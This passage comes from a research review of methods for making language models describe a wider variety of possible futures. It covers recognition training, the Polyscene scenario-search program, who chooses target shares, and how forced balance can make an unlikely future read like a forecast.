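Target shares affect only a model's defaults. Someone who wants an account of the villages needs a model that can write one on request, and Dierking and colleagues had found that one-sided training can destroy this ability. They tried to restore it by training the one-sided Llama models to recognise both views. In each example, the model read a description of a principle, such as putting the group before the individual, and had to choose which of two answers fitted it.

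After a small amount of this training, recognition and steerability were both above 90 per cent on new questions, and the models mostly kept their one-sided defaults. The examples never told a model to adopt a view, but their wording resembled the steerability test's, which may account for some of the improvement. The result suggests that developers can repair steerability with little training and without giving up the default they want. They could, for example, train a model to identify which of two descriptions of 2050 fits the hopes of a monastery and which fits those of a software firm.

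### Searching for futures instead of sampling them

Polyscene, a program described by Abdelwahed and colleagues, chooses futures without a language model, so it avoids favouring the ones that such a model tends to produce. An analyst defines the actors, their goals, the possible events and the effects of each event, and the program returns one chain of events for each outcome it can reach.

The rules exclude chains that make no sense. Each action must serve the actor's aims, respond to someone else, or prepare for one that does either, and the events must form a single story. The program also leaves out the outcome the organisation already expects, since planners use scenarios to challenge expectations.

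In the test on six countries, the program's eight outcomes included all three wars that later broke out, but also wars between Iran and Ukraine and between Russia and the United States, which did not happen. Allowing seven events instead of five raised the number of outcomes to eleven. One of the added outcomes combined the Russia–Ukraine war with a war between Iran and the United States, and those two wars overlapped in June 2025.

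Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the program to shipping, again starting from January 2021. For the Suez Canal, it found the diversion of container ships that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage needed more than five events. For the Panama Canal, it could not find one shipping company's later use of rail to send cargo across the country, because nobody had included a railway.

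The range of futures Polyscene can describe therefore depends on the events the analyst lists, rather than on a language model's tendencies. It would describe a society without private landlords only if the analyst had defined an event that could end private renting. Anyone can read the list and add to it, which is an advantage over a language model, since there is no list of the futures a model has stopped describing. A language model could still write up the outcomes, because a chain of events is dull to read.

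### Safety and requests about the future

The table shows what each trial measured apart from variety, and what it asked for.

| Method | Also measured | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | Length of answers | Metaphors |
| DivPO, DARLING and MoDA | Quality, knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, following instructions | Open-ended requests, hypotheses, future research papers |
| Labels from pretraining | Quality, knowledge, reasoning | Stories, open-ended requests |
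| Stance-distribution matching | Reward on a second value | Everyday decisions |
| Recognition training | Steerability and defaults | Everyday decisions |
| Polyscene | Agreement with later events | Wars and shipping disruptions |

None of the trials with language models reports whether the model still refused dangerous requests. *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that more varied answers may include misleading or unsafe ones. Its minimum quality threshold would exclude these only if the reward model gave them low scores. Keeping the range of subjects a model learned in pretraining carries a similar risk, because the internet text it learned from includes subjects that developers want it to avoid. Researchers could check whether each trained model still refuses by sending it the same harmful requests many times, in every role or with many sampled labels, and counting how often it complies.

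There is just as little evidence about the future. Researchers explicitly asked a language model for something that might happen later only in the task about research papers, and they did not ask for a description of a society in any trial. Some of the open-ended requests may have been about the future, but the results do not separate them.

### Who chooses the target

Dierking and colleagues leave open how developers should choose target shares, though their experiments show that the choice matters. Neither of their targets gave any weight to the neutral middle of the scale, so training discouraged compromise. In one run, the share of neutral answers fell from 24 to 14 per cent. A similar target for 2050 might favour free markets and full public ownership and penalise every mixture of the two.

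A developer could base the shares on a survey of what people want, but a vision held by 2 per cent of the public would appear in only 2 answers out of 100. Equal shares would help such minorities but would depend on how the developer divided up the futures. With equal shares, each of the four societies gets 25 per cent of the answers. If the developer splits the high-tech city into a public and a private version, each of the five gets 20 per cent, so cities get 40 per cent in total. Users could set the shares themselves, though most would probably keep the company's default.

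Companies now make such decisions largely on their own. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company says the studies influenced some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Mowshowitz notes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic's document doesn't specify who has to approve changes to it. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood raises the concern that models may take on the cultural outlook of the specific groups who write such documents. The same could happen with target shares, although a published list of shares would at least be easier to dispute than a preference hidden in a reward model.

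### When balance misleads

Forced balance can also make an unlikely future look likely. If a model describes a surveillance state in 10 per cent of its answers, one in ten users who ask once will read only about that future. Because they cannot see the other answers, they may take the description for a forecast.

A reader could easily take Polyscene's eight outcomes as a guide to the odds, though Abdelwahed and colleagues do not present them that way. Two of the outcomes include a war between Iran and Ukraine, which never happened, and only one includes a war between Russia and Ukraine, which did. Such a reader would conclude that the first war was twice as likely as the second. All eight outcomes include at least one war because the program left out peace, the expected outcome.

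Matching a target exactly makes the problem worse, because a kind of future then keeps its share even if every account of it is poor. The softer version of the method by Dierking and colleagues allows such a kind to shrink. As β becomes very large, its share becomes proportional to

target share × exp(η × highest reward for that kind)

where a smaller η means a stronger pull towards the target. If η is 1 and the best account of the surveillance state scores two points below the best accounts of the other three societies, its share drops from 10 to about 1.5 per cent. But the reward reflects what raters liked, not what could happen. A grim but well-founded future could shrink for the same reason as an absurd one.

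A better safeguard is to apply target shares only to requests about possible futures. Stance-distribution matching already uses a language model to identify which requests a target applies to, and the same step could exclude requests for forecasts. When someone asks what could happen, the model could also describe several societies in one answer and explain which seem likely and why. Each reader would then see the alternatives, and a surveillance state could be included without looking like a prediction.
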